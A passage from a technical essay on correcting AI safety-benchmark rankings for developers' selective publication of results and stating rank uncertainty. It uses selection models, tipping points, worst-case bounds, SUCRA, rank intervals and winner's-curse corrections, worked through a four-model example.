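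Something similar happened to paroxetine CR, a slow-release version of paroxetine. All three of its trials appeared in journals. Its effect compared with a placebo ranked fifth in the FDA data but tied for eighth in the published data. Duloxetine, nefazodone and sertraline overtook it, and only two of sertraline's five trials were published. Paroxetine CR's estimated chance of being the best drug fell from 8.7% to 0.2%.

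Selective reporting can bias a ranking even if no developer is unusually dishonest. Suppose two models are equally safe, and both developers have the slight preference for good results used in the earlier calculation, with a correlation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 15. If one developer publishes 10% of its results and the other publishes half, the first developer's average will be 4.5 points too high and the second's will be 1.5 points too high, so the developer that published less will lead by 3 points.

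Developers can also look worse for testing their models harder. Suppose a developer designs a difficult test, runs it only on its own model and publishes the failures. The additive fit can't use a test run on only one model, so the model's rank stays the same. But readers of the release reports will see failures from this developer and nothing comparable from its rival, and they may well decide that the rival is safer.

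## Correcting for unpublished results and bounding their effect

In the second version of the example, D's developer published only its best result, a 94, so the additive fit ranks D second with an average of 82 instead of the true 72. Readers can't detect this error from the published scores, so any correction depends on an assumption about the missing results. Weakening a strong assumption replaces a single corrected ranking, which may be badly wrong, with a range that is more likely to contain the truth but may be too wide to rank any of the models.

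### Selection models

Selection models make the strongest assumptions. They describe the scores and the decision to publish them together. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, introduced a simple way to correct for selection and applied it to women's work, where economists see wages only for women who have jobs. For AI scores, the two equations could be:

score = model effect + benchmark effect + e

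tendency to publish = a + b × w + v

The developer publishes a result if its tendency to publish, which depends on w and v, is above zero. The term w is an observed factor that affects publication, and v covers every other influence on the decision. The term e is how much better the model did than the additive fit predicts. The method assumes that e and v are normally distributed with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, developers are more likely to publish unusually good results.

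The average e among published scores is then ρσλ, where σ is the standard deviation of e and λ depends on the chance of publication. λ is 1.27 if developers publish 25% of results and about 0.2 if they publish 90%.

D's developer published one result in four. If σ is 6 points and the other models' estimates stay the same, D's corrected average is

82 − 1.27 × 6 × ρ ≈ 82 − 7.6ρ

D falls below B if ρ is more than 0.26, and below C if ρ is more than 0.79, so the accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately ρ is estimated.

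To estimate ρ, an analyst needs w to affect publication but not the score. If ρ is 0.5 and σ is 6, published scores will be 3.8 points too high where the chance of publication is 25% and 0.6 points too high where it is 90%. If w changes only that chance, published scores will be 3.2 points lower where publication is more likely, and the analyst can estimate ρ from that difference. But if w also makes models safer or less safe, the analyst can't tell how much of the difference comes from selection.

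Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, simulated 500 cases with a true ρ of −0.7 and hid about a third of the outcomes. When w affected selection but not the outcome, the estimate of ρ was −0.54 with a standard error of 0.15. When the same variable affected both, the estimate was −0.13 with a standard error of 0.73, which is consistent with almost any value of ρ.

Researchers often use the method without such a variable. *Misaccounting for endogeneity* reviewed 165 relevant papers in leading management journals and found that only 54 claimed to have a valid one. In its simulations, Heckman's method without one was often less reliable than ordinary regression, which ignores selection.

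### What could identify selection in AI results

It is hard to find a variable that affects whether developers publish a safety score but not the score itself. A larger budget lets a developer run more tests, but it also pays for more safety training. A benchmark's age affects whether developers still report it, but they have also had longer to train on older benchmarks.

Release timing is more promising. Suppose a benchmark comes out three days before one model's launch and three weeks before another's. Neither developer has much time to train for it, but the second has more time to run it and add the result to the release report. Timing could then affect whether a result is published without affecting the score much. This approach would need many such cases, and the comparison would be unreliable if a developer had seen the benchmark early.

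Another option is to find results that would be published however they turned out. In another simulation by Toomet and Henningsen, some cases were almost certain to be observed, and the standard error of ρ fell to 0.09 even without a separate variable. The closest AI equivalent is a benchmark that an outsider runs on every model, as Stanford CRFM did for HELM Safety. Those scores show how the models compare when no developer chooses what to publish.

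Even then, the assumption that errors follow bell curves may be wrong. Safety scores often bunch up near 100%, which makes their errors lopsided. When Toomet and Henningsen used lopsided errors in a related model with two outcomes, most of the estimated baselines differed significantly from their true values, even though the model had a suitable extra variable. The software also often failed to reach an answer.

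Large samples don't fix this. In *Sample Selection Models Without Exclusion Restrictions*, Honoré and Hu (2021) used data on about 1.06 million American women, roughly half of whom had a recorded wage. They fitted Heckman's model in two ways that should give similar answers if the errors are normally distributed, but the two estimates of the wage gap between white and other women differed by more than six standard errors. Without normally distributed errors or a variable that affects whether a wage is recorded but not the wage itself, the method generally gives a range rather than a single estimate.

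More than half of Howe's attempts to estimate ρ from AI ability results reached +1 or −1, which suggests that AI tables have the same problem.

### Copas's version and its extension to networks

The statistician John Copas adapted Heckman's model to collections of medical trials. In the version that Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Copas‐Heckman‐Type Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Rare‐Event Meta‐Analysis*, describe, the tendency to publish depends on the trial's standard error, s:

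tendency to publish = β₀ + β₁s + v

Large, precise trials are more likely to be published. The data contain very little information about β₀ and β₁, so instead of estimating them, the analyst picks several plausible pairs of values, fits the rest of the model for each pair and checks how much the answer changes. This sensitivity analysis is more honest than presenting one corrected answer.

Each pair implies a number of unpublished trials. A published trial that had a chance P of being published implies (1 − P)/P unpublished ones, so ten published trials with a 25% chance each imply 30 unpublished trials.

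This number is easier to check for AI than for medicine, because a score matrix shows its blanks. D has one published score and three blanks, so its chance of publication shouldn't be set below 25%. (Privately tested variants of a model leave no blanks, so this limit doesn't cover them.)

The link to precision suits AI less well because a developer can hide a bad result on 4,000 prompts as easily as one on 100. Funnel plots, the usual check for missing trials, have the same problem because they assume that selection mostly affects small studies. Maier, VanderWeele and Mathur (2022), in *Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias*, found that 85% of recent meta-analyses in top medical journals that checked for publication bias used only methods of this kind. For AI, it would make more sense to model publication as depending on who ran the test and whether the developer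 usually reports it.

Zhou and colleagues add a version for rare events. It could be useful for safety tests where good models fail only a few prompts, because the standard method can't handle zero failures without adding an invented fraction of a failure.

*A selection model for accounting for publication bias* (Mavridis, Welton and colleagues, 2014) extends the approach to full networks of treatments. Selection can differ with the set of treatments a trial compares, so trials of aspirin against a placebo can be more selectively published than trials of three treatments. The adjusted differences must still be consistent across the network, so that the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C equals the difference between A and C. The paper uses Bayesian methods because ordinary fitting often fails to converge. These methods can also include outside knowledge about publication.

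A year earlier, Mavridis, Welton and colleagues (2013) had presented an example in *A selection model to explore whether publication bias is more likely*, comparing aspirin, aspirin plus dipyridamole, and a placebo for preventing blocked grafts and arteries. The table gives the odds of failure relative to the placebo, so lower is better.

| Assumed selection | Aspirin | Aspirin plus dipyridamole |
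|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Severe, only in trials of aspirin against placebo | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Severe in all trials | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Aspirin's lead of 0.06 disappears if only its placebo trials were severely selected, and shrinks to 0.02 if all the trials were. (The slides describe the middle row as showing that aspirin is about as effective as the placebo, but the numbers show that it is level with the combination.)

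In some of the designs, the data contained almost no information about selection. In several scenarios, the interval for ρ ran from −0.95 to 0.95. Mavridis and colleagues therefore recommend trying a range of scenarios to see whether the ranking stays the same.

An AI version could give each developer its own ρ, but most developers have published too few safety scores to estimate it. The alternative is to assume that all developers are equally selective. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* made a similar assumption about the published trials of 12 antidepressants. Both of its adjustments reduced all 12 estimated effects and changed the ranking. For AI, this assumption could wrongly penalise a developer that published all its results.

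### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting does not require assuming a normal distribution. The analyst uses visible features, such as a benchmark's difficulty and age, to estimate the chance p that a developer publishes each result. The analyst then weights each published score by 1/p, so a score with a 20% chance of appearing counts five times.

Suppose a model takes ten easy tests and ten hard ones, scoring 90 on every easy test and 60 on every hard one. Its developer publishes eight easy results and two hard ones. The published average is 84, while the true average is 75. The weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for easy tests and 1/0.2 = 5 for hard ones, so the weighted average is

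(8 × 1.25 × 90 + 2 × 5 × 60) / (8 × 1.25 + 2 × 5) = 75

Weighting works here because the two published hard scores are typical of the eight unpublished ones. Suppose instead that the hard scores vary around an average of 60, and the developer publishes the best two, both 75. The weights stay the same because they depend only on the tests' difficulty, but the weighted average rises to 82.5 because the two best results now stand in for eight worse ones. Weighting can therefore correct for a developer avoiding hard tests, but not for it hiding bad results on them.

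The method also needs every kind of result to have some chance of appearing. If the developer never publishes results from hard tests, there are none to give extra weight to. The method is useless for D, because a weighted average of one score is the score itself. Very small chances are also a problem, since a score with a 2% chance of appearing counts 50 times and can dominate the average.

Other methods that use only the observed data have the same weakness. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, deleted half the answers to 140 survey questions and filled the gaps with several methods. With a standard statistical method, 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time when the gaps were random or depended on observed features, but 88% of the time when the gaps depended on the missing answers themselves. They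 estimated a relationship between two answers, which can be less sensitive to this kind of gap than a simple average, so a ranking based on averages might do worse.

### Tipping points

The analyst can also stop trying to estimate how selective a developer was, and ask how selective it would have to be to change the ranking. A pattern-mixture model treats published and unpublished scores as two groups that may differ. In its simplest form,

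unpublished score = predicted score − δ

where δ is the shortfall. The analyst tries different values of δ and records the tipping points, where the ranking changes.

The additive fit predicts 88, 78 and 68 for D's missing scores. Three-quarters of D's scores are missing, so its average is 82 − 0.75δ.

| Average shortfall | D's average | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | A, D, B, C |
| 2.7 | 80 | D ties with B |
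| 5 | 78.25 | A, B, D, C |
| 8 | 76 | D ties with C |
| 13.3 (the true value) | 72 | A, B, C, D |

D loses second place if its missing scores are on average more than 2.7 points below the predictions. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted hidden ability scores, the median error for one score was 4.6 points. If three such errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the median error in their average would be 4.6/√3, or about 2.7 points, so D's second place would be doubtful even if its developer had hidden nothing. D falls to last place only if the average shortfall is more than 8 points.

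This calculation assumes that the predictions for A and C are right. Subtracting the same δ from every missing score can produce a worse ranking, though it may seem fairer. If the true shortfall of 13.3 points is applied to all six missing scores, the averages are 80.7 for A, 80 for B, 72 for D and 69.3 for C. D ranks above C even though D's developer hid three bad results and C's developer only ran out of money. D would fall below C only if the shared δ exceeded 24.

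It is better to use the reason codes to set δ. If there is good evidence that nobody ran a test, δ can stay near zero, apart from ordinary prediction error. If the code is "run but unpublished", the analyst should try a wide range of shortfalls. Blanks coded "unknown" need both treatments, and most blanks in a real table will have this code.

Tipping points are easy to calculate and explain, and they don't require a theory of why developers publish. But someone still has to judge which shortfalls are plausible, and an analyst who wants to defend D's rank can call a 2.7-point shortfall unlikely. The analyst should therefore choose a plausible range before calculating the tipping points, ideally from cases where outsiders later ran tests that developers had left out.

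### Worst-case bounds

The weakest useful assumption is that every missing score lies between 0 and 100. The economist Charles Manski is best known for this approach, which replaces each blank with the worst possible value and then with the best. If a model has published a share f of its scores, its true average lies between

f × published average

and

f × published average + (1 − f) × 100

For D, this gives a lower bound of 94/4 = 23.5 and an upper bound of 23.5 + 75 = 98.5. The bounds are correct if the published scores are, but the distance between them is 100 points times the share of scores that are missing. A model with 7.6% of its scores published, the share of scores filled in across Zeng and Papailiopoulos's full table, would have a range about 92 points wide.

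The first column of ranges below uses no other assumption. The second adds the assumption that no missing score is better than the additive fit predicts. The third keeps that assumption and adds that no missing score is more than 15 points worse than the fit predicts.

| Model | No other assumption | No better than predicted | Also at most 15 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 to 85 | 60 to 84 | 80.25 to 84 |
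| B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 42.5 to 92.5 | 42.5 to 76 | 68.5 to 76 |
| D | 23.5 to 98.5 | 23.5 to 82 | 70.75 to 82 |

Two models can be ranked only if their ranges don't overlap. In the first column, every pair overlaps. Even A and B can't be ranked, although A scored higher than B on all three tests they share, because A might have scored zero on benchmark 1. In the second column, B is certain to beat C. In the third, A beats B and B beats C, so A also beats C, which settles three of the six pairs. D could still be anywhere from first to last.

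The third column is the most useful because it ranks A, B and C correctly and leaves D's position open. But it needs two more assumptions that could be wrong. If scores were missing for reasons unrelated to the results, and the predictions were only roughly right, about half of the missing scores would be better than predicted.

Economists have had the same trouble with wide bounds. Honoré and Hu discuss a popular method that gives the tightest possible bounds under its assumptions, and cite a study that found these bounds "quite wide and largely uninformative". They conclude that researchers in this position must either give up or make more assumptions.

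### Reading silence as bad news

One way to assume more is to treat a blank as evidence of a poor result, on the grounds that D's developer would surely have published good results on the other three tests. Economists call this argument unravelling, and its classic sources are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*.

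Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. An employer will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain from revealing a grade.

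Milgrom's proof requires that sellers can't lie, that reporting is free and that buyers can tell when a seller is holding something back. The last condition clearly fails for AI, since outsiders rarely know which tests a developer ran. If the proof did apply to AI, developers would publish nearly everything and a missing result would deserve the lowest possible score.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information that seems harmless to reveal. In Dye's model, as Smith presents it, there is a chance p that the manager has no information and no way to prove it. Managers with bad news can then hide among those with no news. They publish only results above a threshold T, which equals what a sensible reader would infer from silence:

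T = (pμ + (1 − p)F(T)m(T)) / (p + (1 − p)F(T))

Here μ is the average score of all models, F(T) is the share of models that score below T, and m(T) is the average score of the models below T.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a quarter of developers never ran the test. The threshold for publishing is then 33. Half of the developers who publish nothing never ran the test and would average 50, while the other half have bad results averaging about 17, so the overall average is 33. A reader should therefore rate a model with no published score 17 points below the average of 50. If 81% of developers never ran the test, the threshold is 47 and the deduction is less than 3 points. If everyone ran it, the threshold is 0 and every result is published, as in the earlier unraveling argument.

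AI developers' reporting record doesn't fit unravelling. In Stanford HAI's comparison, developers had reported results for seven leading models in only 5 of 63 safety cells. Dye's model fits better, but only if developers had no result for most cells. Under that model, if scores are evenly spread, developers publish results for a share 1 − √p of the cells, where p is the share for which they have no result. Publishing 5 of 63 implies that p is about 85%.

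That could be roughly right if the labs mostly ran their own private tests instead of the shared ones, but it is harder to believe for cheap, well-known benchmarks. Another explanation is that customers aren't very suspicious of missing scores, so developers lose little by not reporting them. Both models assume sceptical readers, so they don't describe readers who average whatever scores are available.

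Smith explains that if publishing also has drawbacks, a firm will withhold results that aren't good enough to outweigh them. One such drawback is revealing hazardous details, although an overall refusal rate rarely contains any. The theory also doesn't easily explain why company managers often volunteer bad news. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits, and either motive could apply to AI developers.

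Milgrom's second result is more useful for a release report with limited space. If a buyer can take in only k pieces of comparable evidence, the seller shows the best k, and the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This lends some support to assuming that D's missing results are no better than predicted, at least if its developer ran all four tests.

### When a penalty for blanks is fair

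One kind of penalty adjusts the estimate of how safe a model is, so it should depend on how likely it is that the developer hid something. Suppose the reader expects D to average 72 if its developer hid its results and 82 if the developer never ran the tests. If the probability of hiding is q, the expected average is 82 − 10q. D drops below B if q is more than 20%, and below C if q is more than 60%.

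The value of q should be higher if the developer published the same benchmark for its previous model, if it mentioned running the test without giving the score, or if the test is so cheap that a large company would almost certainly have run it. It should be much lower for a small nonprofit with no testing staff. A blank coded "not applicable" shouldn't count against a model at all.

The other kind of penalty is an incentive to publish. The publisher of a ranking could announce that it will treat any developer that doesn't report its result on a listed test as if it did badly. This can be fair if the rule is public well in advance, the test is affordable, every developer has access to it, and the publisher labels the result as a reporting penalty. It could also make the unravelling argument work, because withholding a result would hurt a developer's ranking. But the penalised score would no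 longer be an estimate of safety, so the publisher should show the ranking with and without the penalty.

Counting blanks as zero ignores q, which is why it put A behind B in the first version of the example.

### Judging missing evidence with ROB-MEN

When there isn't enough information to put a number on q or δ, *ROB-MEN* (Chiocchia, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2021) provides a structured way to judge the risk of bias from missing evidence in a network meta-analysis. It labels each estimate with its risk of bias but doesn't adjust the estimate.

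For each pair of treatments, including pairs that no study compared, the reviewer first asks whether known studies left out results because of what those results showed, and whether entire studies might be missing. The reviewer then records either "no bias detected" or "suspected bias" for the pair, and says which treatment the bias would favour.

The reviewer next works out how much each direct comparison contributes to each estimate in the network. If 40% of the evidence for an estimate comes from comparisons suspected of favouring X, and 10% from comparisons suspected of favouring Y, the gap is 30 percentage points. In their examples, Chiocchia and colleagues treat a gap of at least 15 percentage points as a substantial bias towards one side. The reviewer also checks whether small studies give different results from large ones, then labels the estimate "low risk", "some concerns" or "high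 risk".

If two treatments were never compared directly, suspicion about the missing comparison also counts. An estimate can be rated "high risk" when this suspicion and the contributing evidence both favour the same treatment.

Chiocchia and colleagues applied the tool to 18 antidepressants, which form 153 pairs. They generally assumed that missing evidence would favour the newer drug in a pair, except when it was one of four drugs whose manufacturers had provided all their unpublished data. For two pairs, the statistical checks found no problem, but the reviewers still suspected bias because they couldn't rule out hidden studies. They suspected bias in most pairs, but rated most of the final estimates "low risk" or "some concerns".

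In the second version of the example, suppose a reviewer suspects only D's developer. All the evidence about D depends on its one published score. D's lead over B would probably get "some concerns", because B and D share a benchmark. The estimate for A and D would be "high risk", because they don't share one. A's lead over B would be "low risk", because D's score doesn't affect it.

The exception for the four drugs suggests that an AI developer should be rated "no bias detected" if it gives an independent auditor all of its results. The check on small studies is less useful for AI, because a benchmark's size has little to do with whether a developer hides the result.

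Reviewers using the tool may reach different judgements, and Chiocchia and colleagues call for studies of how well they agree. The tool can't compare models in disconnected parts of a network, and a "high risk" label doesn't show how large the bias is or whether the order is wrong. For larger tables, *Semi-automated assessment of the risk of bias due to missing evidence* (Chiocchia, Holloway and Salanti, 2023) describes a web application that automates much of the routine work.

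### Choosing a method

For most safety tables, the best starting point is the additive fit, with a tipping point for each pair of models that readers are likely to compare. The analyst should use the reason codes to set plausible shortfalls, and rank a pair only if no plausible shortfall reverses its order. If nobody can defend a limit on the shortfall, the analyst should use worst-case bounds, even if they leave most pairs unranked.

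Weighting is reasonable only when there is good evidence that publication depends on visible features, such as a benchmark's age. A selection model can provide a corrected estimate if there are hundreds of results and a believable variable that affects publication but not scores. Without both, the analyst should fix ρ at several values and treat the model as another sensitivity analysis. ROB-MEN's labels can accompany any of these methods and are most helpful when assessing the evidence about hidden results requires judgement.

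If the plausible shortfall for every blank is 0 to 15 points, this rule would rank A, B and C in that order and leave D unranked. One more result for D, on a test its developer didn't choose, would be more useful than any of these corrections.

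## Stating how certain each rank is

In the second version of the example, the additive fit estimates averages of 84 for A, 82 for D, 80 for B and 76 for C. A reader can't tell from the order alone whether A's lead over D could easily be noise.

Suppose noise gives each published score a standard deviation of 2 points. A's 2-point lead over D then has a standard error of 2.95 points, from the same circuit calculation as in the network meta-analysis. If the errors follow a bell curve,

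P(A beats D) = Φ(2 / 2.95) ≈ 0.75

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. So A is probably safer than D, but there seems to be a one-in-four chance that D is safer.

### The probability of being best, SUCRA and the P-score

With more than two models, the simplest summary is the **probability of being best**, the chance that a model's true average is higher than every other model's. Analysts usually estimate it by drawing thousands of plausible sets of true averages and counting how often each model comes first. The same draws also give each model's chance of holding any other rank.

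**SUCRA** (the surface under the cumulative ranking curve) uses all of these chances. If F(i, r) is the chance that model i ranks r-th or better among n models,

SUCRA(i) = [F(i, 1) + … + F(i, n − 1)] / (n − 1) = (n − average rank of i) / (n − 1)

A model that always ranks first gets 1, and one that always ranks last gets 0.

Rücker and Schwarzer introduced the **P-score**, which needs no simulation. It is a model's average probability of beating each rival:

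P-score(i) = Σⱼ P(i beats j) / (n − 1)

D's P-score is (0.25 + 0.78 + 0.99) / 3 = 0.67. P-scores and SUCRA values were nearly identical in data on diabetes drugs.

| Model | Estimated average | Probability of being best | P-score | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 75% | 0.91 | 1 |
| D | 82 | 25% | 0.67 | 4 |
| B | 80 | under 1% | 0.40 | 2 |
| C | 76 | under 1% | 0.01 | 3 |

These measures can disagree because they answer different questions, as *Introducing the treatment hierarchy question in network meta-analysis* (2020) explains. In the diabetes data, pioglitazone and metformin had almost the same estimated effect, but pioglitazone's estimate was less precise. Pioglitazone had the higher chance of being best, 23% against 15%, while metformin had the slightly higher SUCRA, 0.780 against 0.773. Newer measures fix some of the problems with these two, but according to *Producing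 treatment hierarchies in network meta-analysis using probabilistic models and treatment-choice criteria* (2024), none fixes them all.

### Why a model with few results can look likely to be best

Suppose four models have the same estimated average. Three have a standard error of 1 point, and the fourth, which has few test results, has a standard error of 5. If the errors are independent, the fourth model has a 43% chance of being best and the others have 19% each. The results are not evidence that the fourth model is safer. Its true average could be far from the estimate in either direction, so it also has a 43% chance of being worst.

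*Bias in identification of the best treatment in a Bayesian network meta-analysis* (Kibret, Richer and Beyene, 2014) measured this effect with simulated medical trials. Three treatments each worked for 50% of patients and a reference treatment worked for 10%, so each of the three good treatments should have had a 33% chance of being best. The researchers repeated every setting 1,000 times. In one set of simulations, the trials compared each good treatment only with the reference.

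When the three equally effective treatments had the same number of trials, each had an average chance of being best between 32% and 35%. When they had one, five and fifteen trials, the treatment with one trial averaged 43% or 44% and the treatment with fifteen averaged 25% to 27%. In a differently shaped network, one of the three treatments reached 49%. Putting more patients in each trial didn't remove the bias.

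The problem mostly disappeared when one treatment was clearly better. When its success rate was 80% and the others' was 20%, its probability of being best was 83% with one trial per comparison and close to 100% with three or more. So the probability of being best is least reliable when models perform similarly, which is when readers most need help choosing between them.

Davies and Galla found that the least-studied treatment was too likely to be ranked best and also too likely to be ranked worst. These two errors nearly cancel in SUCRA, and its bias was about ten times smaller when all the treatments were equally good. When the treatments differed, SUCRA's bias also grew as the numbers of trials became more uneven, but it is still the better choice for a table where some models have taken one test and others twenty.

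### What the standard error leaves out

A's true lead over D is 12 points, so the estimate of 2 points is off by 10 points, or 3.4 standard errors. If noise were the only source of error, a miss that large would happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tables. It happened here because D's developer published only its best result, and the standard error doesn't include the bias from that selection.

More precise scores would make this worse. If each benchmark had enough prompts to cut the noise from 2 points to 0.5, the probability that D beats B would rise from 78% to 99.9%, even though B is really 8 points safer.

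Rankings in medicine can also rest on weak evidence. *Approaches to interpreting and choosing the best treatments in network meta-analyses* (Mbuagbaw, Rochwerg and colleagues, 2017) describes a comparison of six fluids for treating sepsis. Balanced crystalloid had the highest SUCRA, at 84%, followed by albumin at 75%. But the evidence was of low or very low certainty for ten of the 15 pairs of fluids and of high certainty for none, and only one pair differed significantly. The journal's reviewers insisted that the original paper leave out the rankings.

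Mbuagbaw and colleagues point out that a few poor studies can produce the same SUCRA values as many careful ones. A P-score of 0.67 for D therefore needs an accompanying description of the amount and quality of the evidence behind it.

### Rank intervals and partial orders

A **rank interval** gives the range of places a model could plausibly hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build one by testing every pair of models. With rank 1 as the safest,

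best plausible rank = 1 + number of models that are significantly better

worst plausible rank = number of models − number that are significantly worse

In the example, A is significantly safer than B and C at the usual 5% level, and B and D are both significantly safer than C. The tests don't show whether D is safer than A or B. No model is significantly better than D and one is significantly worse, so D's rank interval is 1 to 3. The intervals are 1 to 2 for A, 2 to 3 for B, and 4 for C.

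The four settled pairs form a **partial order**, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. A is ahead of B, but D's position relative to either is unknown. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the same idea for rankings that change with the kind of prompt.

Testing six pairs increases the chance that noise produces at least one false difference. Holm's correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Only A's lead over C remains significant. A's lead over B has a p-value of 0.012, above its threshold of 0.01. D's interval widens to cover every rank from 1 to 4, so it now necessarily includes D's true rank.

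Tests with more data can distinguish nearly every pair of models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on about 160 tasks. After a correction for multiple tests, 34 of the 36 pairs differed significantly. The other two pairs were neighbours in the ranking. One was Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were 1.2 points apart with an interval from −2.9 to 5.1. The correction, which is more lenient than Holm's, is designed to keep the expected share of false differences below 5%, so one or two of the 34 could still be wrong.

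The width of an interval also depends on what the analyst treats as a sample. Neuhof and Benjamini used answers from 15 models to 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of the prompt. Each model had a single certain rank when they counted every answer as a separate observation. But when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects someone might ask about, the intervals overlapped, and three models could plausibly have ranked fourth.

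The second approach is usually better for safety, because a buyer cares about more than the exact prompts in the benchmarks. Another suggestion is to set a margin below which a difference doesn't matter in practice. With a margin of 2 points, even A's lead over B would be unsettled.

Analysts often make rank intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and ranking the models each time. These intervals can miss the true rank too often when models are tied. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true rank at least 95% of the time did so only 66% of the time when there were ties. Intervals based on pairwise tests did so 98% of the time.

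The same paper combines the intervals from several tasks into a prediction of a model's rank on a new task. This assumes that the new task comes from the same pool as the old ones. D's published test doesn't meet that condition, because D's developer picked it for its result.

### The winner's curse

The top-ranked model usually got there through both quality and luck, so its score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the **winner's curse**, and it happens even if every developer publishes all its results.

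Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much of a top score is luck. Their method works as follows for a benchmark with N tasks:

1. Draw m tasks at random, with m smaller than N, allowing repeats.
2. Rank the models on those tasks and find the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat thousands of times, average the differences, and multiply by √(m/N), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier.

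The result is the amount to subtract from the published top score. The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on. The method works for near-ties, where the ordinary bootstrap fails, because it draws fewer than N tasks.

SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 tasks, had results for 173 systems. The two leaders, both built on Claude 4.5 Opus, tied at 79.2%. The correction lowers their scores by 0.9 points to 78.3% and the third system's score from 78.8% to 78.2%, which shrinks the gap from 0.4 points to 0.1. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

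The ranks were even less certain than the scores. The two leaders each came first in about 30% of the random draws, and the third system came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the top tier because each system's 80% rank interval included sixth place. With 99% intervals, the top tier would have 29 systems.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. The largest correction was on a LiveBench test with 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models shared the top tier. Many safety benchmarks have more than 50 prompts, but SimpleSafetyTests has only 100. Halving the expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

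To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winners on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations with known true scores, it removed most of the average inflation, which fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. Individual top scores were still noisy, with the typical size of the error falling only from 1.97 points to 1.55.

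The correction by Xu and colleagues wouldn't fix the example. They warn that selective reporting can add bias that the correction doesn't cover. Their method also starts from a table with a result for every model on every task, and most safety tables are far from complete.

### Dropping a few results

Another way to test a ranking is to see how little data must be removed to change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for several rankings based on the Bradley–Terry model in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two AI models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ranking. Refitting confirms any change they report, but the method can miss others.

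In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes (0.003%) changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-placed version had surprisingly lost, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, produced a much more stable ranking. Changing which model ranked first took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the better questions and judges may explain the difference, but the gap between the top two models also matters.

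The Arena result is less serious than it sounds. Two nearly tied models can swap places after almost any small change, and a rank interval would probably have shown that they were close. And no one would lose exactly those two votes by accident. The check is still useful because it identifies the results that a rank depends on, so someone can recheck them.

In a sparse safety table, it makes sense to test the ranking by removing one score, one benchmark or one developer's first-party results at a time. This test misses the error in the example, where D is ranked two places too high. Removing D's 94 takes D out of the ranking altogether, and removing any one of the other nine scores changes nothing because the ten scores fit the additive model perfectly, so the ranking looks very stable.

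### A reporting template

No single number covers both noise and missing results, so a ranking should give several facts about each model. For D, the entry would be:

| Item | Entry for D |
|---|---|
| Estimate | Average of 82, which is 2 points below A (95% interval for A's lead: −3.8 to 7.8) |
| Rank interval | 1 to 4, after Holm's correction |
| Tests taken | 1 of 4 |
| Share run by third parties | 0 of 1 |
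| Tipping point | Falls below B if its missing scores average more than 2.7 points under the predictions, and below C at 8 points |

The rank interval accounts for noise and the tipping point for missing results. The two rows between them help a reader judge how plausible a shortfall as large as the tipping point is. A shortfall of 2.7 points would be plausible for a model whose developer ran its only published test, but less plausible if outsiders had run three of the four tests.

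The template leaves out the probability of being best because it can favour models with few results. A publisher that wants a one-number summary could add the P-score, as long as it appears next to the other rows.

B's entry would have a lower estimate, 80, and the same rank interval. But B has scores for all four tests, so no missing score could lower its average. A buyer choosing between the two should probably pick B, unless good evidence shows that D's developer never ran the other three tests.

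## Choosing which missing tests to run

In the second version of the example, D's high rank depends on one score, from a test that its own developer picked. Another result for D would help, but D is missing three, and an analyst may be able to run only one test.

### Choosing a test for precision

The uncertainty of an additive fit depends on which cells are filled, and the scores in them make no difference. An analyst can therefore calculate how much a test would help before anyone runs it. With the ten published scores, the variance of A's lead over D is 2.18s², where s² is the noise variance of a single score. One more test would lower it to:

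| New test | Variance of A's lead over D |
|---|---|
| D on benchmark 3 or 4 | 1.08s² |
| D on benchmark 2 | 1.16s² |
| A on benchmark 1 | 1.54s² |
| C on benchmark 3 or 4 | 2.06s² |

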